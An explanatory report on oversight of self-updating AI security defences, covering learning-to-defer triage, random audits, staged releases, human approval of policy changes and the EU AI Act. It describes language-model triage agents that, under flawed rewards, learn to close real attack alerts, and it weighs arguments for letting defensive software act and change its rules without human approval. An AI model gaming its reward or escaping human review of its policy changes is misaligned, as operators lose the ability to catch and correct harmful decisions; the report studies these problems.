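An older version of the traffic software, still in use for some customers, kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so those who blocked bots would have turned away many legitimate visitors. Noor and Jiang caused the same kind of harm deliberately.

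Cloudflare (2026) acknowledges that new software had to pass several tests before it reached all customers, while configuration changes such as the feature file spread worldwide in seconds. On 5 December 2025, another rapid change, meant to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability, took down 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes.

By May 2026, Cloudflare rolled out most configuration changes gradually and reversed them automatically if problems appeared. Cloudflare says that under the new design, software that can't read a new feature file keeps using the old one or, if there is no old one, lets traffic through without the usual bot protection. That is better for websites than an outage, but an attacker who could trigger this failure would get past the bot filter.

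Work on these improvements caused another outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an attempt to automate the removal of customers' internet address ranges, which employees had done by hand. A bug made the software select every range instead of only those awaiting deletion. It withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 ranges in the 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. The damage would have been greater if the software had withdrawn them all at once. Cloudflare now plans to stop changes automatically when they are too fast or too broad.

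### What reviewers and staged releases can miss

A human reviewer could have caught some of these problems. They might have noticed that SED's new rule would block every invitation, although straight after a real attack they might have approved it as a sensible precaution. Slow poisoning is harder to spot. A reviewer could reasonably approve a 10% rise in the server's baseline every week, because each rise would look like ordinary growth. Comparing the baseline with the one from six months earlier would show the increase.

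Staged release works well for catching updates that crash machines. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the machines it eventually affected, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped the release there. Even a much smaller first stage would have revealed the fault within minutes.

A small trial may not reveal that a new policy has stopped detecting attacks. Suppose an organisation faces 30 detectable attacks a month (again an invented figure), spread evenly over its machines. If it tries the policy on 1% of those machines for a day, the chance that any of them will be attacked is only about 1%, so the trial would almost certainly look successful even if the policy detected nothing.

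A loss of detection can look like an improvement. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model screened alerts before analysts saw them. False alarms fell from 32.7 a day to about 3. But the model also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which it could see evidence of an attack, and the share of attacks that reached analysts fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%. Anyone who monitored only crashes, complaints and analysts' workload after such a release would have considered it a success. The researchers could measure the loss because they knew which events were attacks.

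An organisation can get similar information by staging harmless test attacks during each phase of a release and counting how many the new policy detects. This would reveal a general decline in detection, but it would reveal a blind spot like the one Karlsen and Eilertsen created only if one of the test attacks came from Alice's account.

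## Learning when to pass an alert to an analyst

With learning to defer, a triage system chooses whether to judge each alert itself or hand it to an analyst, and the analyst's answers improve its later choices. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes an early version, in which the software learns from examples of an expert's decisions both how to classify a case and when to leave it to the expert. The software should hand over the cases that the expert is more likely to get right. These aren't always the hardest ones for the software, because an analyst might also have to guess at those, and asking would then waste time.

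### Comparing the costs

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) treats deferral as one more possible answer with its own cost: a fixed charge for consulting the expert, plus a charge if the expert is wrong. In a SOC, suppose the software believes that an alert is an attack with probability p. Let M be the harm of a missed threat, F the cost of a false alarm and T the cost of an analyst's time. If the analyst is always right, the expected costs are

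- closing the alert: pM
- treating it as an attack: (1 − p)F
- passing it to an analyst: T

and the software picks the lowest. The table uses invented costs of M = 1,000, F = 100 and T = 5. A false alarm here means that the software isolates a healthy machine.

| Probability of an attack | Close | Treat as an attack | Pass to an analyst | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 2 | 99.8 | 5 | Close |
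| 2% | 20 | 98 | 5 | Pass on |
| 97% | 970 | 3 | 5 | Treat as an attack |

Under these costs, the software closes alerts below 0.5%, acts on those above 95% and asks about everything in between.

Analysts sometimes miss attacks. If they miss one in ten, the expected loss from passing an alert on is 5 + 100p, where p is the probability of an attack. The lower threshold rises only slightly, from 0.5% to 0.56%, but the upper one drops from 95% to 47.5%. When an attack is more likely than not, the risk that an analyst will dismiss it outweighs the risk of isolating a healthy machine.

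Analysts also have limited time. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) account for how each handover delays later cases, so the best threshold depends on the length of the queue. If a backlog raises the penalty for passing on an alert from 5 to 25, the software will close any alert below 2.5%, including the 2% alert in the table. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the team with alerts before the real attack.

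### The CSIRO system

Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, applied the idea to ranking alerts. Their system, L2DHF, comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and has three parts:

1. **Classifiers.** Four machine-learning models together label each alert critical, high, medium, low or normal.
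2. **A store of past answers.** If an analyst has already judged an identical alert, the system reuses that answer.
3. **A deferral agent.** For the remaining alerts, an RL policy chooses whether to accept the classifiers' label or ask the analyst.

The agent observes the classifiers' label and how closely the alert resembles those in the store. For each of 6 or 12 numbers that summarise the alert, it sees which category of stored alerts has the same value, or a code for "unknown" if none or several do. It also sees which category is closest overall. Its reward depends on what the analyst says:

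| Agent's choice | Analyst's answer | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the label | None | 0 |
| Ask | The label was right | −5 |
| Ask | Wrong: the alert is normal | 1 |
| Ask | Wrong: the alert is low | 3 |
| Ask | Wrong: the alert is medium | 5 |
| Ask | Wrong: the alert is high | 7 |
| Ask | Wrong: the alert is critical | 9 |

The reward includes no penalty for accepting a wrong label, even if the alert is critical. When alerts are considered one at a time, asking an analyst about a possible critical alert increases the expected reward only if the chance that the classifiers have mislabelled it exceeds 5/14, or 36%. An agent that followed this reward exactly would not ask about an alert with a 30% chance of being a mislabelled critical one. Jalalvand and colleagues say the reward values can be adjusted, but they didn't tune them.

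The agent keeps learning while it runs, so the policy for when to ask changes without anyone approving the change.

### What the tests measured

Jalalvand and colleagues tested L2DHF on UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017, two public collections of network traffic with labelled attacks. They simulated 12 weeks of work with about 400 alerts an hour. A single analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews, which took from 1 minute for a normal alert to 4.5 minutes for a critical one.

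The baselines for L2DHF were the classifiers alone, a fixed rule that sends an alert to the analyst whenever fewer than three of the four classifiers agree, and an RL agent without the classifiers. That agent processed only 6.5% of the alerts in one dataset and 15.6% in the other.

| | Classifiers alone | Fixed rule | L2DHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **UNSW-NB15** | | | |
| Accuracy on critical alerts | 84.1% | 86.4% | 97.7% |
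| Critical alerts misplaced | 1,344 | 1,154 | 197 |
| High alerts misplaced | 921 | 618 | 167 |
| **CICIDS2017** | | | |
| Accuracy on critical alerts | 62.4% | 60.0% | 100% |
| Critical alerts misplaced | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| High alerts misplaced | 249 | 206 | 4 |
| Normal alerts marked as threats | 2,068 | 48 | 992 |

The accuracy figures for the fixed rule and L2DHF cover only the alerts that their deferral step processed. On UNSW-NB15, L2DHF processed 99.7% of the critical alerts, so the improvement there is real. But most of the errors it corrected were critical alerts that the classifiers had marked as high, which a SOC would investigate anyway. The classifiers alone marked only ten critical alerts as medium or low, and L2DHF reduced that to two.

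The perfect score on CICIDS2017 is harder to interpret. L2DHF processed only 10% of all alerts before the analyst's time ran out, including 348 of the 553 critical ones. It took alerts in the order of the classifiers' labels, and all 21 critical alerts that the classifiers misplaced were labelled "normal", which put them at the back of the queue. The classifiers were 62.4% accurate, so they labelled about 345 of the 553 correctly, almost exactly the number that L2DHF processed. L2DHF may have scored 100% mainly because the alerts it reached were already labelled correctly. Jalalvand and colleagues assume that the classifiers were also 62.4% accurate on the 205 critical alerts it did not reach, but if most of those were mislabelled, L2DHF as a whole barely outperformed the classifiers alone on critical alerts.

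On UNSW-NB15, L2DHF passed 37% fewer alerts to the analyst by the end, down from 16 an hour in the first 500 hours to 10 in the last 500. The fixed rule passed on very few alerts in that dataset, so part of L2DHF's better accuracy may come from asking the analyst more often. RL agents make some choices at random early on to learn what happens. Under the published schedule, random choices fell from about 38% of decisions in the first period to 8% in the last, which could account for some of the decline in alerts. On CICIDS2017, L2DHF passed on a steady 13 alerts an hour, compared with 16 for the fixed rule.

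### A simulated analyst who is never wrong

No human analyst took part in these tests. Whenever the agent asked for an analyst's answer, the software gave it the correct label from the dataset. Jalalvand and colleagues explain that the agent needs hundreds or thousands of answers to learn, and that occupying skilled analysts for weeks would disrupt their work.

The results therefore show what the agent can learn from perfect feedback, but not how it would perform with people who get tired, disagree or make mistakes. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* puts the study in its lowest tier of evidence because the feedback was simulated. The store of past answers could make mistakes worse. If an analyst marks one attack as normal, L2DHF will give every identical alert the same label without asking again, and it has no way to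 correct the entry. Jalalvand and colleagues suggest having several analysts confirm an answer before the system stores it, or auditing the store regularly.

### AI² and the daily budget

Researchers were rationing analysts' attention years before L2DHF. Uncertainty sampling, which dates from 1994, has people label the examples that a model is least certain about. *AI 2* (Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2016) describes a security system that also learns from a small number of carefully selected examples, but selects them differently.

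AI² summarises each user's activity in 24 numbers a day and shows the analyst a fixed number of cases. Half are the users whose behaviour is most unusual. The other half are those ranked most likely to be attackers by a model trained on the analyst's earlier answers. The system retrains every day with the new answers.

Veeramachaneni and colleagues simulated 12 weeks of this on 3.6 billion recorded log lines. With 100 cases a day, AI² found 143 of 318 known attacks, compared with 42 for a system that looked only for unusual behaviour. With 200 cases a day, AI² found 86.8% of the attacks in the last week, compared with 7.9% for the simpler system. The simpler system did unusually badly that week; three weeks earlier, the figures were 80.6% and 38.7%. Any attack that nobody had reported counted as legitimate activity, so the true detection rates are unknown.

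### Confident mistakes

Deferral works only if the software can detect when it might be wrong. It may misclassify an attack unlike any in its training data as harmless. Suppose it gives such an alert a 0.1% probability of being an attack when the true figure is 3%. The cost rule above will close the alert, at an expected cost of 30, when asking an analyst would have cost 5. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) warns that detectors' confidence scores usually don't match how often they are right.

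*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* shows that a confidence limit may help little. In its experiments, one language model wrongly closed 31 of 59 attack alerts. It still wrongly closed 17 when the researcher let it close an alert only if its confidence was at least 90% and a separate risk score was below 0.9. Smaller models trained for the task gave 90% confidence for every answer because all their training examples did, so the confidence limit had no effect on them.

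Training one of these models further with RL made the problem worse. After ordinary training on labelled alerts, it wrongly closed 36% of alerts from types of attack it had never seen. After RL, the figure rose to between 43% and 86% in six separate runs. The reward may explain this. Closing an alert earned 1 point if it was harmless and lost 1 if it was an attack, while sending it for review earned 0 or 0.5. For an attack probability p, closing therefore pays when

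(1 − p) − p > 0.5p

or p < 0.4. An agent that learned this rule would close alerts with a 39% chance of being an attack. A second round of ordinary training, by contrast, cut the wrongful closures to 13%.

Software can also become overconfident when it searches too little. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents use five common methods to investigate 1,247 alerts by searching the logs. Every method dismissed at least 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts. One method dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% of those for which at least one search returned a record. An empty search may just mean that the agent searched in the wrong place.

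Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. The system closes an alert only after finding positive evidence or searching thoroughly. This cut the share of missed attack alerts to 3.1% and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, only slightly more than the 18.0% that were attacks. But the system was designed around failures on the same alerts used to test it, and nearly all the attacks were two kinds of web scanning.

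### Mistakes that hide themselves

A system that learns from analysts' answers gets feedback only on the alerts it passes on. If it classifies a certain kind of alert as safe too early, it stops passing on those alerts and never receives the answers that would correct it.

Saketos and colleagues deal with this by making the software use a low estimate of its own accuracy until it has enough evidence to raise it. In a test with 50,000 questions, their formula estimates accuracy at only 27% after 10 correct answers out of 10, 88% after 100 out of 100, and 99% after 1,000 out of 1,000. Under the invented costs above, and ignoring the queue, the software would need about 2,600 reviews without an error before it closed alerts by itself.

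The method was tested on mathematics and medical questions, on the assumption that experts are always right and that the software's accuracy never changes. In security, accuracy can drop as soon as attackers try something new, and by then the software may have stopped passing alerts to analysts.

### Checking closed alerts at random

One remedy is for analysts to check a random sample of the alerts that the software closed. Because the sample doesn't depend on the software's confidence, it can reveal mistakes in alerts that the software would never have passed to an analyst. The checks also supply the missing answers for the sampled alerts. Chen and colleagues use such checks to trigger relearning in REFINE.

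The arithmetic is the same as for REFINE's perfect scores. If a share m of closed alerts is wrong, a 95% chance of finding at least one error takes at least this many random checks:

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m)

| Closed alerts that are wrong | Checks needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Analysts in the university SOC gave 8 minutes as the minimum for an ordinary ticket. At that rate, 3,000 checks take 400 hours. A team that checked 100 closed alerts a day would need a month. If the software closes 10,000 alerts a day and 1 in 1,000 of those closures is wrong, it will make about 300 mistakes in that month. The calculation also assumes that the analyst recognises every error and doesn't simply accept the software's verdict. An analyst who notices only 80% of the errors would need about 3,740 checks.

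A useless system can also have a low error rate among the alerts it closes. The survey cites measurements from one SOC where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. In such a SOC, software that closed every alert would wrongly close about 1 in 10,000, and analysts would have to check about 30,000 closed alerts to be 95% sure of finding at least one missed attack.

Checking some kinds of alert more often makes the task manageable. Suppose 1 in 1,000 closures is wrong, but all the errors are in a new kind of alert that makes up 1% of closures. One in ten closures of that kind is then wrong, and checking 29 of them gives a 95% chance of finding an error. The team has to guess which kinds are risky. Obvious candidates are alerts from new software and alerts unlike any that analysts have judged. AI² does something similar by using half its budget on unusual behaviour, whatever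 its trained model predicts. Some checks should still be completely random, because an attack that imitates routine activity would not look unusual.

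## Human approval of changes to the policy

Random checks reveal a bad policy only after it has made mistakes. Requiring a person to approve each policy change beforehand could prevent some of those mistakes. Under this proposal, software closes alerts, blocks addresses and restores machines by itself within set limits, but it can't change those limits or the rules it follows.

### Counting the hours

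Suppose a defence takes 5,000 actions a day and its policy changes ten times a day (all figures here are invented). If approving each action takes 3 minutes, approving all of them takes 250 hours a day, or full-time work for about 31 people. Approving the ten policy changes at 30 minutes each takes 5 hours. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that under the European Union's AI Act, a company that sent every action to a reviewer would comply with the wording of the oversight rule but defeat its purpose.

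Changes to the policy also deserve the longer review because a wrongly approved rule can keep shutting out legitimate users until somebody notices, whereas a wrongly approved block affects only one address.

The time saved depends on how often the policy changes. The KTH framework that relearns from a digital twin replaces its policy every 10 minutes, or 144 times a day. If each review took 30 minutes, reviewing one day's changes would take 72 hours. An organisation could instead approve a range of values for a parameter and let the software adjust it within that range, but a range that looks narrow can contain very different policies. In the example where three alerts in a row lead to a restoration, the false-alert rate was 0.2. If an engineer let the software adjust that rate between 0.15 and 0.25, any value above about 0.217 would leave the belief below 70% after three alerts, and the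 software would no longer restore the server.

A limit on how many decisions change would be safer here too. For example, the software could update its model without approval as long as the new version would have made fewer than 1% of last week's decisions differently from the version a person last approved.

### Changes that can't wait

A half-hour review of an urgent change could finish too late, because attackers now move through networks in under 30 minutes, according to a report cited in *AgenticCyOps* (Mitra, Patel and colleagues, 2026).

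Approval rules can treat loosening a policy differently from tightening it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference design for organisations that run many AI agents, requires two signatures before any change that gives agents more authority. Either signatory can reduce that authority at once and notify others afterwards, and the change then goes through the ordinary process. The justification is that refusing an action by default creates no new security risk.

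That reasoning is doubtful for defensive agents. Removing an agent's power to isolate machines reduces its authority but also gives an intruder more time. A rule that blocks more traffic is stricter towards attackers but can also lock out legitimate users, as the attack on SED did. A security team would therefore have to check whether each change could let more attacks through, interrupt more services, or both. In an emergency, a new rule could take effect immediately and expire after a few hours unless a person approved it.

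### From proposal to release

The full approval path has seven steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | What happens | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | The proposer records the old rule, the new rule and the reasons | Advice only |
| Replay | The new policy runs on past incidents, and a report lists the decisions that differ | Tests on alert-handling rules |
| Approval | A person accepts, edits or rejects the change | One test, on links between assets |
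| Shadow trial | The new policy only recommends, while the old one stays in charge | In use for controls on AI traffic |
| Limited release | The new policy takes over a small part of the network, then more | In use at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare since their outages |
| Rollback | Software or an engineer restores the previous version | In use at Cloudflare |
| Record | A log shows who approved the change and why | One small simulated test |

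The use of a step in practice shows that it is workable, but not how many bad policies it catches. Researchers do not appear to have tested the full sequence of steps on a self-updating network defence.

*A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) proposes change-control rules for the policies that decide which devices may join a network. One threat it considers is an insider who edits the policy so that an attacker's device is placed in the wrong part of the network with extra privileges. Under the proposed rules, only authorised administrators may edit the policy, a log records the state before and after every change, and changes to stored credentials need two people. Software also compares a fingerprint of the policy file with a known-good version and raises an alert if they differ, because otherwise anyone able to edit the file could bypass the approval process.

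The same rules tie each policy to a particular version of the organisation's threat analysis. A new analysis therefore prompts a review of the old rules, which could help with exclusions that nobody is responsible for removing.

**Replay.** A replay translates a change into consequences that a reviewer can judge. Take the earlier example of 1,000 servers, 100 of them compromised. Lowering the threshold from 70% to 45% means restoring a server after two alerts in a row instead of three. Over the first three checks, with the original false-alert rate, the expected results are:

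| Threshold | Compromised servers restored | Healthy servers restored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 22 | 7 |
| 45% | 36 | 36 |

The reviewer can now ask whether removing 14 more intruders justifies interrupting 29 more healthy servers, a trade-off that "70% → 45%" alone would not have shown.

Replays can catch serious mistakes, as the full test of REFINE's drafts did. But the records leave out undetected intrusions, and they can't show how an attacker would have reacted to a different response. Simulation can fill part of that gap. Hammar and colleagues suggest that operators can treat rollout simulations as a "what if" analysis of possible threats and countermeasures, although the results depend on the same model that the reviewer may be trying to check.

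*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a full process for updating the rules that restrict what an AI agent may do. Engineers edit only a copy of the active policy. The copy must meet thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed, and then pass an independent human review. It next runs in "shadow" alongside the active policy, and engineers examine the cases where the two disagree. If they disagreed on 1% of 5,000 daily decisions, examining those 50 cases at 3 minutes each would take two and a half hours a day.

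*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes shadow trials in a gateway that controls a company's use of AI models. New limits first run against real traffic without blocking anything, and administrators can test a draft rule against current usage. Without this step, a new limit can block people as soon as it takes effect, because it also counts earlier usage.

A shadow trial is less informative when the defence's actions affect what happens next. If the active policy restores a server after three alerts, the trial can't show what would have happened under a new policy that waits.

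**Limited release.** *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) lists five phases for introducing a policy that blocks outdated login methods: a very small, low-risk group; a few more such groups; small and medium-sized operational and technical teams; larger business groups; and everyone else. The trial graded administrators' plans against these phases but did not test whether the phases themselves were good practice. Starting with low-risk groups limits the damage from lockouts, but it makes it even harder to notice that a change has weakened detection, because those groups may see few of the attacks that matter.

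Rolling back a policy can be harder than reinstalling an old file. In the AAM/5C design, each version of the policy has a number, and the system rejects permissions issued under numbers below a set minimum. Lowering that minimum to restore an old version would also revive permissions revoked since then. The design therefore republishes the old content under a new number and cancels the permissions issued under the faulty version.

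Rolling back a self-updating defence requires restoring more than its policy. If an engineer reinstalled last week's classifier in AACT, the Sophos triage system, the system would still have this week's investigation rates. Similarly, a wrong answer in L2DHF's store would remain after its deferral policy was rolled back. With each saved policy, the organisation needs a matching copy of everything else that affects decisions, including the model of the network and settings such as α.

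Restoring the policy also doesn't undo what the faulty version did. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026), about software that blocks traffic to and from connected devices, recommends an expiry time for each block. A block would also end or narrow if an administrator overrode it, new evidence arrived or the policy changed.

The same framework recommends logging the model version, risk score, confidence, action taken and any override. The AI gateway saves each policy change and its log entry in a single operation, so neither can exist without the other. Administrators can add to the log but not rewrite it. They can also see whether the version they saved is the one in force, which matters when a change takes time to spread.

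Addington (2026), in *From Playbooks to Decisions*, tested structured records of agents' decisions with two analysts in 50 simulated scenarios. The average time to audit a decision fell from 8.6 seconds with unstructured logs to just under 5 with structured records. That is hardly enough time to judge whether a new policy is wise, so the result mainly shows that analysts can find information faster in an orderly log.

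### An expert reviews 656 proposals

The best evidence on the approval step comes from *The Context Flywheel* (Plotnikov, Benhemo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the security company Sola Security. It describes a shared model of how the parts of a company's computer systems relate to one another. AI agents consult this model when they investigate security findings. If the model lacks a connection they need, the agents work out the connection from raw data and propose adding it. Once accepted, the connection becomes available to every organisation that uses the model, though no organisation's own data is shared.

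One proposal linked functions, which are small cloud programs, to the "stack" that created them. A stack is a set of cloud resources deployed together, and each function carries a tag naming its stack, so the link is reliable. The expert accepted this proposal after correcting how it read the tag. Another proposal linked functions to content-delivery services only because both belonged to the same cloud account. The expert rejected it because it would have connected every function in an account to every content-delivery service in that account.

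Automatic checks first removed proposals that were malformed, empty, already in the model or specific to one organisation. One expert then reviewed the remaining 656, which came from the working environments of 21 organisations. The expert accepted 278 (42%) but edited 171 of those, so only 16% of the reviewed proposals (107) were acceptable as written. A reviewer who could only approve or reject would have had to reject many useful proposals or let their errors through. A single automatic correction could have made 81 of the edits, but the other 90 had to be made by hand.

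These results suggest that a change should not be approved automatically just because agents keep proposing it. The expert accepted 42% of the links that agents had proposed five or more times and 47% of those they had proposed once. A classifier given only how often and how widely a proposal had recurred ranked an accepted proposal above a rejected one 51% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Plotnikov and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that agents write the same flawed query whenever they meet the same common finding. In a defence that learns from attacks, an attacker might also be able to prompt the same proposal repeatedly.

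The content of a proposal was more informative. After the review, the expert wrote down the recurring reasons for rejection as rules, such as not linking two things just because they share an account. A classifier that used automatic checks based on these rules ranked accepted proposals above rejected ones 78% of the time.

Plotnikov and colleagues then calculated how much work the rules would have saved:

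| Filter before review | Proposals left for the expert | Share the expert would accept | Accepted links lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 656 | 42% | 0 |
| Clear-cut rules | 481 | 56% | 8 |
| Clear-cut rules, then a language-model judge | about 315 | 77% | about 39 |

The result for the clear-cut rules alone was almost the same when they were chosen using four-fifths of the proposals and tested on the rest. They removed 25% of the queue and lost 2.5% of the accepted links. Adding the less clear-cut rules would have lost 49% of the accepted links, so these rules work better as warnings to the reviewer. About one in five rejected proposals broke no rule that software could check.

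These figures are probably optimistic because the expert wrote the rules after seeing all 656 proposals, and splitting the proposals afterwards doesn't remove that advantage. Plotnikov and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a test on the next batch to future work. The study also measures agreement with a single reviewer, so a second expert might have accepted a different set.

The proposals were links between assets rather than response actions, which carry a different balance of risks. Being strict makes sense for links because a wrong one misleads later investigations, while agents can propose a missed one again. Rejecting a useful detection rule, however, could leave an attack unnoticed in the meantime. The automated help with edits was also poor. A language model reproduced only 28 of the expert's 171 edits and would have rewritten or rejected 76 of the 107 links that needed no change.

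### What a reviewer can read

The expert could read each proposed link as a query with an explanation, but someone asked to approve a retrained neural network has no such text to read.

One option is to watch the policy at work. Hammar and Stadler built a tool for stepping through an attack. It shows the defender's belief, the measurements behind it and the probability of a defensive action, next to a map of the attacker's progress. In their demonstration, the policy probably responds when the attacker scans for open ports, because the scan causes a spike in the measurements. If the attacker uses a simpler "ping" scan to find machines, the measurements don't change and the policy doesn't detect the scan. An average score would not reveal this weakness. However, the tool shows only the attacks that someone chooses to replay, and the map is available only because the researchers staged the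 attack themselves.

In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) examine how a policy develops during training. They track the learner's estimates of how much reward each action will bring, the errors in those estimates, and which past experiences it practises on most. These signals can show that a learner has settled on a narrow tactic too early, or is repeating a worthless action that happens to earn points. They also showed that replaying the most surprising experiences more often, a popular way to speed up learning, can make learning worse in large simulated networks.

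Goel and colleagues studied simulated attackers, though they expect the method to work for defenders too. They haven't tested it with practitioners. The signals would probably help the engineers who train a policy more than the manager who approves it, since training can go well and still produce a policy that restores the payroll server on payday.

A third approach is to train a readable model to imitate the network. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) turns a learned policy into a decision tree, a series of simple questions that lead to an action. The tree is first trained on examples of the original policy's decisions. It then makes decisions itself and is trained on what the original policy would have done in each situation it reaches. Without this second stage, small errors could lead the tree into situations missing from its training examples.

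The tree only approximates the network. If the two agreed on 98% of 5,000 daily decisions (again an invented figure), the network would still differ from the tree the reviewer had read on 100 decisions a day. The organisation could avoid this by using the tree itself to make the decisions, if it performed well enough.

Readable policies don't necessarily perform worse. *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (2024) builds a CAGE-2 defender as a behaviour tree, the kind of diagram that Potteiger and colleagues used for their attacker. Against an attacker that changed strategy partway through, the defender's average reward was 39% better than a leading learned policy's. Some of the tree's branches contain learned components, however, so a reviewer could see when the defence switches behaviours but not fully how each one works.

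Short written rules such as REFINE's are the easiest to review, but a language model interprets them, so even a clearly worded change needs a replay.

### Software that audits the changes

In Mitra and colleagues' AgenticCyOps design, software replaces the human approver. The design divides a SOC's work among four groups of AI agents, which monitor, analyse, respond and report. After an incident, the reporting agents propose changes to detection rules and playbooks. An "Improvement Loop" then audits each proposal against the organisation's policy and past behaviour before saving it. All such changes go through this route, and the system keeps earlier versions.

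People can oversee the whole process and start tasks themselves, but the design sends them only the proposals that fail an audit. A harmful change that passed the audit could take effect without anyone approving it. The auditor may also miss the same problems as the proposing agent. Plotnikov and colleagues cite research in which accurate language models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

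Mitra and colleagues evaluated the design on paper. They traced four possible attacks through it and concluded that it would stop three of them within the first two steps. They also found 56 places where one component accepts another's input without independent verification, compared with 200 in a design where every agent can reach everything. Fewer unchecked connections should make attacks harder, but the count doesn't measure how often the Improvement Loop would approve a bad rule. A SOC could keep the single route and the saved versions and add a person's approval at the end, using the audit to prepare the review.

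### Whether EU law requires approval

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. According to the text reproduced in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), they must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that the article requires the power to override, not just a person's presence.

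Most SOC tools probably fall outside this rule because they aren't high-risk under the Act. An AI system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water or critical digital infrastructure. The Act's explanatory text, in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as an example of a high-risk system. Software that only triages security alerts there would not be high-risk.

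The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take the same view, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The guidelines are not law. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

The exemption is less clear for a tool with more than one purpose. McCann FitzGerald lists controlling or supervising another safety system among the functions that make a component high-risk. If a water company's defence could also take over the pumps' safety controls, it might therefore not count as "solely" for cybersecurity. Products may be another exception. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes an earlier Commission document on wireless devices that treated some AI cybersecurity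 components as high-risk.

A change in the law may invalidate that interpretation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrows the definition of "safety component". A system now performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. However, the amended definition, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, still includes components whose failure would endanger people or property.

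The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

Even for a high-risk defence, Article 14 would not determine who must approve a new policy. It requires oversight proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and gives people power over the system's output and operation. A defence that rewrites its own rules every night might still comply if its operators could reverse any restoration and stop the software at any time.

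## How well human oversight works in practice

A legal power to override a defence is worth little if the people who hold it seldom notice mistakes or notice them too late. Security specialists disagree about how often that happens, and many who argue about it in public sell products whose appeal depends on the answer. They mostly argue about whether a person should approve each action, and few discuss who should approve changes to the policy.

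### The case for letting software act

*Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026), published on the trade site eSecurity Planet, makes the most forceful recent case for autonomy. Aubley is chief executive of Sevii, which sells autonomous defence software. He blames part of the SOC's troubles on human oversight that "borders on bureaucratic", and proposes software that investigates every detection and repairs the damage within minutes, without waiting for approval at each step. Aubley accepts that the outcomes won't always be perfect, but argues that defenders now give attackers a 241-day head start on average.

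The proposal is milder than its subtitle, "It's Time to Take AI Off the Leash". Software would repair low-risk machines automatically, but people would still approve isolating, restarting or patching high-value systems. Aubley also wants the system to learn from experience but doesn't explain who would approve what it learns. Because the software would reason about each case instead of following a playbook, a SOC would have less written policy to review.

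*Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026) reports similar views from the RSAC security conference in March. Francis deSousa, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, which sells security services, said that human approval is too slow against attacks run by AI agents. Shaun Khalfan, PayPal's head of security, removes people from the process only where the company is completely certain that a pattern is harmful. Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of security, warned that reviewers could end up with the boring task of ticking off AI actions, and wants people on the loop instead of in it. Khalfan and Smith protect their own companies, so a sales motive is a less likely explanation for their views.

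TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), from its coverage of August's Black Hat conference, extends the argument to AI agents in general, which companies will soon deploy by the thousands.

### How fast attackers move

The usual measure of an attacker's speed is breakout time, the interval between taking over one machine and moving to another. The average for criminal groups was 29 minutes, down from 48 the year before, according to CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report as quoted by the security company e2e-assure. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and one intruder was stealing data four minutes after getting in. Both companies sell defences against such attacks.

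DeSousa said that breakout times had fallen from more than ten minutes to under 30 seconds. In CrowdStrike's figures, the fastest intrusion on record had a breakout time under 30 seconds, but the average is more than 60 times as long.

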